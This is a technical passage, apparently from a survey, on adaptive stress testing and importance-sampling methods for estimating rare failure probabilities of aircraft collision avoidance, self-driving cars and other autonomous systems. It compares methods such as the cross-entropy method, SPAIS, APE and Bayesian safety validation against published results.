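The search's success rate of 18% is different from the failure probability, which separate studies quoted by Lee and colleagues estimated by direct simulation. In about 6 million encounters, a later ACAS X prototype had a near-collision probability of 1.74 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a thousandth of the search's success rate. That is about 1,040 near collisions, enough for a relative standard error of 3% if every encounter is weighted equally. Plain Monte Carlo was therefore practical for measuring the risk, and the search was used to explain how the remaining failures happen.

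Lee and colleagues also give a probability density for each path, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude-crossing case. These densities help rank paths, but they are not the probabilities of the events. A density depends on the units used, so measuring climb rates in feet per second instead of feet per minute would change it by a factor of 60 at every step.

### Comparing two systems

An engineer replacing one system with another may want to know where the new one fails and the old one does not. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators side by side, one for each system, with the same seeds. Both aircraft encounters therefore unfold identically until the two systems give different instructions. The reward has the following parts:

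- R if the first system fails, or −d₁ if it does not
- −R if the second system fails, or +d₂ if it does not
- the log-likelihoods of both paths.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. They found 28 paths on which ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not, and 39 on which the reverse happened. They find the 39% difference between these counts reassuring because ACAS X also did better in direct simulation.

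The difference of 11 paths is weak evidence by itself. It would be only 1.3 times what chance typically produces even if all the paths were independent, and paths from the same starting position are not. The number of starting positions is a better measure. There were 10 from which only ACAS X failed and 22 from which only TCAS failed, a difference about twice what chance typically produces. Neither count measures how much safer ACAS X is. In the direct simulations of about 6 million encounters, TCAS's failure probability was 25% higher than that of ACAS X.

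ACAS X alerts pilots later than TCAS does, which helps it avoid unnecessary alerts. In one set of encounters it issued about half as many. The differential search found rare encounters, mostly with an aircraft climbing or descending very fast, in which the later alert left too little time. TCAS sometimes instructed aircraft to cross in altitude and then reversed the instruction just before they crossed. Lee and colleagues reported these findings to the ACAS X developers, and they contributed to the case for certifying the system, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

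### A car approaching a pedestrian

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The car braked for pedestrians in the road but ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into it. At each time step, the adversary set six numbers for each pedestrian, two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity.

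They compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes the simulation state and outputs the average disturbance to apply. The network can make small adjustments to a disturbance, which a search over seeds can't do. The reward for each step used −log(1 + M) instead of the exact log-likelihood, where M is the disturbance's distance from its expected value, in standard deviations. A total closer to zero means a more ordinary path.

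| Scenario | Simulation steps, tree search | Simulation steps, deep learning | Path score, tree search | Path score, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane centre | 4.9 million | 800,000 | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane centre | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The tree-search figures are the average number of steps a single run took to reach its first collision. The paper multiplies them by 100 to represent the work needed for confidence in the result, and concludes that deep learning needed less than 1% as many steps. This is true of the first and third scenarios, but in the second the figure is 43% even after the multiplication. Without the multiplication, tree search needed far fewer steps than deep learning in that scenario. The comparison is also uneven because the deep-learning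 figures cover training until the adversary settled on a solution, not just until the first collision.

Deep learning more clearly outperforms tree search at finding likely paths. A seed determines all the disturbances at a step together, so tree search kept adding small measurement errors that didn't contribute to the collision. Even with these errors removed, tree search scored only −71, −15 and −104.

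In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian walked into the car, so the engineers learned little about the car. The car was to blame only in the second, where it ignored a pedestrian who was about to step off the kerb. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) identifies two general weaknesses of the method: it finds failures that no driver could avoid, and it keeps finding similar ones. The paper changes the reward to favour paths that differ from earlier ones and collisions that follow improper driving by the car, as defined by formal rules. These changes produced a wider range of relevant failures.

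The deep-learning adversary also needed access to the simulation state, and it handled only one starting position at a time. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed both limits with a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps. The network takes the initial condition and the previous disturbance as input, so the simulator can remain a black box.

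They divided the range of initial conditions into 32 regions and ran the other methods from the centre of each. Tree search found a collision from 21 centres, and recurrent networks trained separately for each centre found one from 30. The single general network found one from 25 centres, but its collisions were more likely on average. When it could also try other starting points within each region, it found a collision in all 32.

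Warner and colleagues' truck system was harder to make fail. The truck never crashed in 2,000 random episodes in which another vehicle cut in ahead of it, so its failure probability in that scenario is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. After training for 1,000 episodes, the adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test episodes.

These collisions show that a search for the most likely failure can settle on a very unlikely one. Their average log-likelihood was −2,870, compared with −1,491 for collisions found by a diffusion model, a generative network that the researchers trained to produce a variety of failures. That difference is a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹ in likelihood, although the paths may also have differed in length. The adversary's collisions also resembled one another, and it pushed the position estimate to the right before the collision although only a leftward error was needed.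 However, the diffusion model caused a collision in only 3.1% of its episodes, and each collision took over 20 times as much computing as one of the adversary's.

### Why a likely failure is not a failure probability

Adaptive stress testing returns a likely failure path but does not estimate the failure probability p. Even a perfect search would leave p unknown, because p is the sum of the probabilities of all failing paths, and the most likely one can be a tiny part of that sum.

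In the drone example, the chance of gusts in all of the last five steps is 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵. The chance of 12 or more gusts in 50 steps is 0.0032, so the failure probability p is about 0.0032. The most likely failing path, which has gusts only in the last five steps, has a probability of 8.7 × 10⁻⁸, or one part in 37,000 of p. It is 4.8 million times as likely as any single path with exactly 12 gusts, but there are 121 billion of those paths. A perfect adversary would return the path with five late gusts. If the engineers then made the drone immune to late gusts, p would fall by only about 0.3%.

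Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, suggest that the most likely failure gives a bound, since every other failure is at most as likely. This bounds the probability of each individual path, but to bound the total failure probability p, a tester would have to multiply by the number of possible paths. The drone has 2⁵⁰ paths, which gives a bound of about 100 million, useless for a probability. When disturbances are continuous, the number of paths is infinite. They also warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can get stuck on a path that is only locally the best.

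A search that finds no near collision is equally hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues point out that either none is reachable from that starting position or the search missed one.

Importance weights don't easily solve the problem. Tree search and hill climbing don't provide any. When the adversary is a trained network, its distribution at each step is known, so a tester could calculate weights for its runs, but an adversary that has learned to repeat one kind of failure covers other kinds poorly. The same research group later developed methods that do estimate p, including the one in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023).

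### Reusing an adversary on the next version

Engineers usually test many versions of a system, and an adversary trained from scratch on each one repeats much of its earlier work. In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) reuse what adversaries learned from earlier versions, much as DeepMind's predictor learned from checkpoints of the agent. They consider DeepMind's method unsuitable for their problem because it predicts failure from initial conditions, while their adversary acts at every step.

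They transfer the action value Q(s, a), the total reward an adversary can expect if it chooses disturbance a in state s and then acts optimally. The adversary receives 1 for a failure, and each step adds a small multiple of the log-likelihood.

An action value reflects how easily an adversary can cause a failure, whereas a failure predictor's score estimates how often the agent fails under ordinary disturbances. A pedestrian at the kerb who tries to cause a collision might succeed nine times in ten, while one who walks normally might cause a collision only once in a million crossings. The action value would then be high and the failure probability tiny. Transferred values therefore help an adversary find failures but do not indicate how common those failures are.

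Corso and Kochenderfer combine old and new values with a method called attend, adapt and transfer, or A2T:

Q(s, a) = w₀(s) Q₀(s, a) + w₁(s) Q₁(s, a) + … + wₖ(s) Qₖ(s, a).

Q₁ to Qₖ are the values learned from k earlier versions, and they stay fixed. The adversary learns Q₀ from scratch on the new version. It also learns the weights, which add up to 1 and can differ from state to state. It can therefore rely on an old solution where that still works and on Q₀ elsewhere.

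This does not help if the old solutions are systematically wrong everywhere. For example, if the new task is a mirror image of an old one, an adversary that follows the old values will turn the wrong way in every state. Corso and Kochenderfer therefore add learned linear transformations before and after each old network, which can correct for the new task being a reflected or rotated version of the old one.

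They tried both versions on four series of tests. The first two took place on a grid, where the adversary tried to run into the agent as it headed for a goal. The first series used ten checkpoints from one training run, and the second used equally competent agents on differently arranged grids. The other two involved a pedestrian crossing the road and a car with a blind spot. In the third, the blind spot shrank from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions of the car, to imitate a system that improves. The fourth used nine cars with blind spots in different places, chosen to be as dissimilar as possible.

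The table shows how many training steps the adversary needed to match the near-best performance of one trained from scratch.

| Series of tests | Basic A2T | With transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, checkpoints of one agent | 50% fewer for some versions | slightly less improvement |
| Grid, dissimilar layouts | more than from scratch | up to 50% fewer |
| Car, shrinking blind spot | over ten times fewer for some versions | about the same as basic A2T |
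| Car, dissimilar blind spots | less improvement for many versions | more improvement for many versions |

Transfer from weaker versions of the same system worked without any transformation, which supports the idea behind the continuation approach. However, in both series where the system improved, the adversary's initial advantage from transfer shrank with each version, and the gain in final performance was largest in the middle of the series. Corso and Kochenderfer suggest that the early versions were easy to defeat without transfer and that the late ones had few failures left to exploit.

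A simpler approach is fine-tuning, which continues training the previous adversary. Corso and Kochenderfer retrained only the last layer of its network. The retrained adversary started well, but in three of the four series it never matched an adversary trained from scratch. They suggest that the earlier layers had not learned features useful for the new task.

A small change to a system can make an adversary trained against it much less effective. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained an adversary to steer two ships into the path of a third, which had a collision avoidance system. The adversary caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. When the researchers changed the avoidance system so that the ship turned to port instead of starboard, the same adversary caused a collision in only 19.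 A tester who reused the adversary might have concluded that the new version was more than three times as safe, but the number fell because the adversary had learned to exploit turns to starboard.

After further training on a mixture of both versions, the adversary caused collisions in 55 of the 100 situations with either version. This training took 10 million steps, as many as the original. Sitorus and colleagues do not report results for an adversary trained from scratch on the port-turning version, so it is unclear whether the earlier training reduced the training needed for that version.

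### From a cheap simulator to an accurate one

A detailed simulator may be too slow for the thousands of runs that an adversary needs. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first find a failure in a cheap, simplified simulator and then adapt it to the accurate one. They use the backward algorithm, which trains an agent from a single example by starting near the end of it:

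1. Run adaptive stress testing in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure.
2. Replay the same disturbances in the accurate simulator to obtain a path, which may or may not end in a failure there.
3. Start training runs ten steps before the end of this path, where the adversary needs only a few more disturbances to cause a failure.
4. When a batch of runs contains a failure, move the starting point four steps earlier. Repeat until it reaches the beginning.
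5. If a starting point produces no failure within a set number of batches, move back anyway. After five such moves in a row, discard the path as an error of the cheap simulator.

The adversary chooses partly at random during training, so it can depart from the example and find a nearby failure that does occur in the accurate simulator.

Koren and colleagues tested this on the pedestrian crossing with four pairs of simulators. The table shows how many simulation steps the adversary took to find a failure.

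| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Accurate steps, ordinary method | Accurate steps, backward algorithm | Accurate steps, also reusing the cheap-simulator network | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filter for noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
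| No simulated laser scanner (lidar) | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

Without reusing the network, the backward algorithm needed between 4.7% and 44.1% as many accurate steps as the ordinary method, and the failures it found were somewhat more likely. But in three of the four cases the total number of steps went up, because the algorithm ran so many in the fast simulator. In the third case, it saved 26,200 accurate steps but added 112,000 fast ones, which saves time only if an accurate step takes more than four times as long as a fast one.

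The difference can be far larger with industrial simulators. In a fifth case, Koren and colleagues used DriveSim, a detailed driving simulator made by Nvidia. After 265,450 steps in the faster simulator, the backward algorithm found a failure in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took ten hours, or about nine seconds a step. They did not report running the ordinary method, but 45,000 steps at that speed would take more than four and a half days.

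Reusing the network trained in the low-fidelity simulator saved the most steps when it worked. In several other trials the reused network found no failure, although the backward algorithm did when it started with a new network. Koren and colleagues suspect that the old network's choices had too little randomness left to explore alternatives. They recommend trying the old network first and starting again with a new one if that finds no failure. The old network could not be reused in the lidar case because the two simulators took different numbers of disturbances as input.

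Starting from the low-fidelity simulator's failures biases the search towards similar ones. Koren and colleagues consider this a minor concern when the goal is to find one instructive example, but they warn that it could be a critical flaw in risk estimation and lead to a serious underestimate. For instance, if the car crashed because of an error in how it processed lidar data, a low-fidelity simulator without lidar could not produce that crash as a starting point for the backward algorithm.

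## Sampling distributions learned from the agent under test

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained their failure predictor on weaker agents because they expected the standard adaptive methods to fail on pass-or-fail results. They did not check this by running one such method, the cross-entropy method, on their agents. Other researchers have built sampling distributions from the tested system's own runs, without weaker agents, and their results show where DeepMind's argument holds.

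### The cross-entropy method

De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, describe the standard version:

1. Draw a batch of cases from the current proposal, which at first is P.
2. Rank them by a score that rises towards failure. Set a temporary threshold that the top tenth pass, or use the real threshold if at least a tenth already pass it.
3. Refit the proposal to the cases that passed, counting each by its importance weight.
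4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the real one.
5. Draw a final, larger batch from the last proposal and calculate the weighted failure rate.

Their example is a network of five links with random lengths, which fails if the shortest route across it is at least 2 units long. The links average between 0.1 and 0.4 units, so this is very rare. In step 3, the new average for each link is

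Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where the sums run over the cases that passed and xᵢ is the link's length in case i. With 1,000 draws a round, the threshold rose from 0.575 to 1.03, 1.50, 1.92 and finally 2. A last batch of 100,000 draws gave a failure probability of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative standard error of 3%. Plain Monte Carlo needed 100 million draws and about 2,000 times as much computing for the same precision.

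Each round makes failures roughly ten times as common, so five rounds are enough for an event with a probability near 10⁻⁵. The humanoid's failure rate is about as low, but with a pass-or-fail outcome, the first 1,000 episodes would have less than a 1% chance of including a fall, so step 2 would usually have nothing to rank. Uesato and colleagues were therefore right about the signal they used. The method can learn from a binary signal only if failures occur in the first batch, as with the language-model answers in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*.

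Instead of a binary signal, the experiments could have used a graded score, such as the lowest head height in each humanoid episode or the smallest gap between car and wall for the driving agent. Nobody has reported trying either. Such a score helps only if near misses happen under similar conditions to failures. The cross-entropy method also needs a family of distributions it can adjust, and it is not obvious what that would be for a stored list of 60 million poses.

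### Why weights degenerate in long episodes

Most of the newer methods change the disturbances at every step, as adaptive stress testing does, and not just the initial condition. Let P(xₜ | sₜ) be the ordinary probability of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ, and Q(xₜ | sₜ) its probability under the proposal. The importance weight of the whole episode is

w = Π P(xₜ | sₜ)/Q(xₜ | sₜ).

Everything else that happens in the simulator has the same probability under both distributions and cancels. The tester therefore does not need to know the simulator's equations.

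The price is that small differences between P and Q multiply along the episode. Suppose that the logarithm of each step's ratio varies independently, with a variance of 0.02. A typical ratio is then only about 14% away from its usual value. Over 200 steps the variances add up to 4. If the logarithm of w follows a bell curve with variance σ², the effective sample size as a share of the runs is

n_eff/n ≈ (E[w])²/E[w²] = e^(−σ²).

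For σ² = 4, the effective sample size is e⁻⁴, or about 2%, of the number of runs, so 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 180. In a 200-step episode, this corresponds to keeping about 98% of the effective sample size at each step, since 0.98²⁰⁰ is about 0.02. Doubling the episode to 400 steps squares the fraction that remains, leaving the equivalent of about three runs out of 10,000.

This loss is avoidable in principle, because the variations at different steps can cancel. Let V(s) be the probability that the system fails from state s, which extends f\* from initial conditions to every later state. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the best proposal for the case where the disturbance fully determines the next state s′:

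Q(x | s) = P(x | s) V(s′)/V(s).

The ratio P/Q at each step is then V(s)/V(s′), and the product along a failing episode is

V(s₁)/V(s₂) × V(s₂)/V(s₃) × … = V(s₁),

since V equals 1 once the system has failed. Every failing run from the same start would have the same weight, however long it took. A real proposal only approximates V, and the estimate suffers to the extent that its errors at different steps fail to cancel.

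### A proposal that depends on the state

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a neural network to choose the distribution of disturbances based on the current state. Their largest test has 200 steps with six disturbances each, or 1,200 random numbers per run. A single normal distribution over all of them would need about 720,000 variances and covariances. The network instead takes the 13 numbers that describe the state and outputs a normal distribution over the next six disturbances.

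The ideal proposal would draw failing runs in proportion to their ordinary probability. Delecki and colleagues bring the network close to this target by minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ P(τ | failure) log [P(τ | failure)/Q(τ)],

where τ is a complete run. This becomes very large if Q gives a tiny probability to a common kind of failure, so minimising it pushes the proposal to cover all kinds. The reverse divergence averages over runs drawn from Q, and a proposal can score well on it while ignoring half of the failures. Only Q depends on the network, so minimising the forward divergence amounts to making the failing runs as probable as possible under Q. The cross-entropy method has the same objective.

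The difficulty is obtaining failing runs to learn from. Delecki and colleagues first relax the target. Instead of counting a run as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, they use a smooth curve,

1/(1 + e^(−m/β)),

where m is the amount by which the run's score exceeds the failure threshold (negative for a safe run) and β is 0.01. A run that falls short by 0.01 counts 0.27, and one that falls short by 0.05 counts 0.007. No run counts exactly zero, so even among safe runs the method can prefer the more dangerous ones.

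They then use Markov score ascent, which maintains a set of runs and gradually replaces them with better examples of failure:

1. Train the network to reproduce the ordinary disturbances, so that testing starts from P.
2. Draw a batch of new runs from the current proposal, and store each run's score and importance weight.
3. Pair each new run with one in the maintained set. Calculate for both runs the importance weight times the smooth count, and divide the new run's value by the old one's. If this ratio is 1 or more, replace the old run. Otherwise, replace it with a probability equal to the ratio.
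4. Adjust the network to make the disturbances in the maintained set more likely.
5. Repeat from step 2. At the end, average the weighted outcomes of all the stored runs.

Step 3 is independent Metropolis–Hastings, a standard way of drawing from a distribution known only up to a constant factor. With enough repetitions, the maintained runs follow the relaxed target. Step 4 has an advantage over the cross-entropy method because it counts every maintained run equally. A cross-entropy update multiplies each run's contribution by its importance weight, so in a long episode a single run with a very large weight can determine the whole update. Importance weights still affect step 3, where a run with a very large weight can keep its place for many rounds.

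Delecki and colleagues call the method SPAIS and tested it on four simulated systems:

- a pendulum that a simple controller balances against random twisting forces, and which can fall either way
- a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, with disturbances to the pedestrian's movement and the car's measurements
- an aircraft collision avoidance system, with disturbances to the other aircraft's climb rate
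- a system that stops an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, starting at 578 feet with the nose 27 degrees down, with disturbances to its measurements of orientation and rotation.

They compared it with plain Monte Carlo, a cross-entropy method that used the same distribution in every state, and PG-AIS, from Corso, Kim and colleagues. PG-AIS also learns a state-dependent proposal and raises a temporary threshold, but it multiplies each run's contribution to the update by the full product of weights. Each method had 50,000 runs in total, including those it learned from. The table gives the average error over ten repetitions as a percentage of p, followed by the spread between repetitions.

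| | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Steps × disturbances per step | 20 × 1 | 100 × 5 | 40 × 1 | 200 × 6 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | −39 ± 99 | +15 ± 36 | +30 ± 55 | +39 ± 88 |
| Cross-entropy | −54 ± 5 | −22 ± 11 | −18 ± 50 | +63 ± 175 |
| PG-AIS | −41 ± 28 | −26 ± 55 | −91 ± 10 | −91 ± 45 |
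| SPAIS | −4 ± 6 | −2 ± 13 | −5 ± 27 | +6 ± 10 |

SPAIS had the smallest average error on all four systems. Its errors are about as large as the uncertainty in the reference values, which came from 10 million random runs each and have relative standard errors of 4% to 7%. To match the spread of SPAIS's estimates, plain Monte Carlo would need roughly 600,000 runs for aircraft collision avoidance (12 times as many as SPAIS) and 14 million for the pendulum (280 times as many).

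On the pendulum, the cross-entropy proposal also missed a failure region. It pushed only one way, so it found one of the two kinds of fall and estimated the failure probability at about half of p. Its ten estimates nevertheless varied slightly less than those from SPAIS. A proposal that ignores the state has to push in the same direction throughout, whereas SPAIS pushes the pendulum in whichever direction it is leaning. On the F-16, SPAIS increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft began to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

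All of this depends on a graded score, because with only pass or fail, nothing would steer the maintained set towards failure until a run failed. At these failure rates, the first failure would take 15,000 to 51,000 random runs on average, between a third of the test budget and all of it.

A bell-curve proposal can also waste many of its draws in the gap between two kinds of failure, as *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) points out. That paper uses a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, and searches for failures in the simple space. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) combines several bell curves and limits each to a few directions of variation, which keeps the number of quantities to learn manageable. Corso, Kim and colleagues train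 several proposals and weight each run by P divided by the average of its probabilities under those proposals, so a run that one proposal rarely produces does not get a huge weight if another produces it often.

### Accelerated Policy Evaluation

A method can avoid multiplying weights by learning V directly. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, treat the environment as an adversary that chooses what happens next, such as how another car moves. Their method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), receives a reward of 1 on reaching a failure and 0 otherwise. After every step from s to s′, it makes two updates:

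1. Move the estimate v(s) a small distance towards w(r + v(s′)), where r is the reward and w is the importance weight of that one step.
2. Set the probability of the disturbance that has just occurred in proportion to P(x | s)(r + v(s′))/v(s), with a fixed minimum, so that the adversary favours disturbances that lead to more dangerous states.

The second update moves the proposal toward the ideal one given above, with v in place of the unknown V. The first uses the estimate for the next state instead of waiting for the end of the episode, so it never uses more than one step's weight. However, the final estimate is the learned value v for the starting state rather than an average of weighted outcomes, so it includes any error in v and lacks importance sampling's guarantee of unbiasedness. Xu, Huang and colleagues prove that v converges to the right value when the states and actions are few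 enough to list in a table. In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.004, APE needed 8,884 steps to settle, compared with 78,300 for plain Monte Carlo.

For larger problems, learned functions replace the table, so the proof no longer applies. The experiments with this version used a car turning left across another car's path, in an easy and a hard setting, and a simulated lunar lander. The results table gives averages and standard deviations over five repetitions.

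| | True p | Average APE estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, crashes common | 6.34 × 10⁻² | 6.27 × 10⁻² | 6.27 × 10⁻² |
| Left turn, crashes rare | 1.70 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.78 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.88 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Lunar lander | 1.30 × 10⁻³ | 1.28 × 10⁻³ | 1.28 × 10⁻³ |

In the rare setting, APE's estimates settled within about 1,000 episodes, while plain Monte Carlo would need 1.76 million for a 95% chance of seeing one crash. The average estimates are close to the failure probability p, or at least roughly the right size, but their standard deviations are as large as the averages, so a single run of APE could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. On the lunar lander, plain Monte Carlo's standard deviation was a third of APE's.

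A cross-entropy method did worse, and more dangerously, because its estimates were always practically zero in both left-turn settings, even though it sampled crashes more often than APE did. Xu, Huang and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on a few kinds of crash. In the rare setting, its mean squared error was still lower than APE's, because an estimate of zero is wrong by only p, which is tiny when crashes are rare. Mean squared error is therefore a poor way to choose between estimators of rare failures.

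APE learns from a binary reward, which seems to contradict DeepMind's claim. But in the two easier tasks, failures were common enough to occur by chance. For the rare crashes, Xu, Huang and colleagues started from a warm-start distribution, in which the other car's behaviour varied more than it really does, so crashes appeared from the beginning. DeepMind used weaker agents for the same purpose.

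A search can also supply the first failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for collisions between a car and a pedestrian using Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves promising states and returns to them to explore further. It found collisions without using the distance between the car and the pedestrian, in scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve. Go-Explore does not estimate how common the failures are.

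### Landing in gusts

Lipkis and Agogino first train an adversary with the stress-testing reward, which favours likely failures, and then use it to build a proposal. At each step, the proposal draws an ordinary disturbance and, with 95% probability, adds the push that the adversary selects. They then estimate p from the weighted runs.

One test of this method uses a problem with an exact answer. A small aircraft approaches a runway in ten steps, and a random gust moves it sideways at each step. The approach fails if the aircraft arrives more than 1 unit from the centre line. The standard deviation is 0.1 for the starting offset and 0.03 for each gust. The aircraft does not steer, so its final position is the sum of the starting offset and the ten gusts, and the failure probability p is 4.023 × 10⁻¹³.

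After 25,000 training episodes, the adversary had learned to push the aircraft outwards, whichever side it was on. Ten million weighted runs then gave an estimate of 3.253 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low. The standard error was 1.378 × 10⁻¹³, or 42% of the estimate. Plain Monte Carlo would need more than ten trillion runs to reach that precision.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than the standard error. The proposal changes the gusts but draws the starting offset from P. The offset accounts for more than half of the variance in the final position, so the most common way to fail is to start far off the centre line and then drift further. About half of p comes from starts more than 5.3 standard deviations out, and ten million random starts contain about one of those. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a few extreme starts were drawn, and the standard error cannot account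 for those that were not. Shifting the starting offset as well as the gusts would correct this.

Mixing in ordinary gusts gives little protection against large weights, because the 5% share caps the weight of each step at 20, and over ten steps the cap is 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. Lipkis and Agogino report that estimates worsen as episodes get longer, and that a partly trained adversary consistently gives underestimates. They recommend checking that training has converged and calculating a separate upper bound from plain Monte Carlo.

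Their slides on the study also report that an adversary caused a near collision in 97% of its attempts against the avoidance system for small drones, but give no failure probability for that system. For later work, they propose sampling failing runs with a Markov chain that starts from the adversary's behaviour, and working with log probabilities to avoid unstable weights.

### Bayesian safety validation

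When only one or two numbers describe the initial condition, a tester can use pass-or-fail results to map failures across the whole range. Moss and colleagues did this for a neural network that detects runways in camera images during landing. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, generated images in a flight simulator, and counted a failure whenever the network missed the runway.

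Their failure predictor is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untested point from the results nearby and also gives the uncertainty of its prediction. Each round of testing adds three points:

1. the point where the prediction is most uncertain, with extra weight at first for conditions that are common under P
2. a point on the predicted boundary between passing and failing
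3. a random draw from the predicted failure region, in proportion to P.

After 333 rounds, the detector had failed in 571 of 999 tests, where random testing would have produced about six failures. The estimate of the failure probability p settled at 0.0058 after just over 400 tests. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 17,000 tests to reach a relative standard error of 10%.

Moss and colleagues compute this estimate from the Gaussian process, not by weighting the 999 results. If the same input always gives the same outcome, they lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over the range, use the Gaussian process to label each point as pass or fail, and add up the share of P that falls on the failing points. The estimate is only as good as these labels, and no importance weight corrects for a failure region that they miss. On three artificial problems with known answers, the error after 999 tests was below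 1%, but the true failure rate of the runway detector is unknown.

An experiment with two separate failure regions and 90 tests in total compared three ways of choosing test points. Choosing only boundary points gave an average error of 94%, because the method tended to refine the edge of one region without searching for the other. Drawing only from the predicted failure region gave 22%, and choosing only uncertain points gave 4.4%. Combining all three gave 3.6%. Most of the accuracy came from exploring uncertain points, which is feasible when 90 points can cover the whole space.

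For systems whose outcomes are partly random, Moss and colleagues switch to self-normalised weights on the actual outcomes. They tested this on an agent that must locate itself from noisy observations and stop near a target. In random testing, the agent failed to stop in 0.041% of 100,000 episodes. The guided tests produced this failure about 9% of the time and gave a steadier estimate with fewer episodes.

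Mapping the range becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. A grid with 500 values for each of the 12 numbers that define one of DeepMind's tracks would have about 2 × 10³² points. The computation needed to fit the Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of tests. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses the same runs to fit a Gaussian process and to build a proposal distribution. This method also relies on a graded output.

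Moss and colleagues could rely on pass-or-fail results because their failures were rare under P but not across the range of inputs. In one of their artificial problems, plain Monte Carlo could not produce an estimate within its budget of about 250,000 draws, yet a third of the points chosen evenly across the range failed. A tester in that position needs only a wider range of test conditions, not a graded score or weaker agents. This approach would not work for the humanoid, which seldom fell even from the poses that DeepMind's predictor ranked worst.

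## Self-driving cars tested in deliberately dangerous traffic

An outside tester of a self-driving car often has neither the car's training log nor any earlier version of its software. Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University, Henry Liu of the University of Michigan and their colleagues instead use a simple published model of how a car behaves in traffic as a stand-in for the tested car. With this model, they predict when a nearby vehicle could endanger the tested car, and then make that vehicle behave dangerously more often than a human driver would. They use importance weights to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic from the resulting crashes.

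The group starts from what it calls the curse of rarity, which Liu and Feng (2024) define in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* as the rarity of safety-critical events in high-dimensional spaces. American drivers crash on average about 1.9 times per million miles, so measuring a crash rate takes a lot of driving. The group argues that rarity also makes learning harder, because a neural network that learns from ordinary traffic gets nearly all its data from moments when nobody could have caused a crash, and the noise from those moments drowns out the few that matter. Importance weights also become degenerate on long highway drives if the tester alters every choice, since a drive can involve hundreds of vehicles that each make a new choice every second.

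### Altering only the critical moments

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, first built a simulation of ordinary highway traffic, which serves as the operating distribution P. They built it from University of Michigan records of people driving on highways in daylight and on dry roads. Every second, the simulation randomly selects one of 33 manoeuvres for each vehicle: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 rates of acceleration or braking. The probability of each manoeuvre matches how often the recorded drivers made it in a similar situation.

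The naturalistic and adversarial driving environment, or NADE, follows the same rules except at critical moments. At each time step, the simulator does the following:

1. For every manoeuvre u open to a nearby vehicle, look up its natural probability P(u | s) in the current situation s.
2. Use the stand-in to predict the chance that the tested car will crash if the vehicle makes that manoeuvre.
3. Multiply the two numbers. The product is the manoeuvre's criticality.
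4. Add up the criticalities for each vehicle and find the vehicle with the highest total. If that total is above a threshold, such as zero, the moment is critical.
5. At a critical moment, choose that vehicle's manoeuvre from the natural probabilities with probability ε, and otherwise in proportion to criticality. All other vehicles behave naturally.

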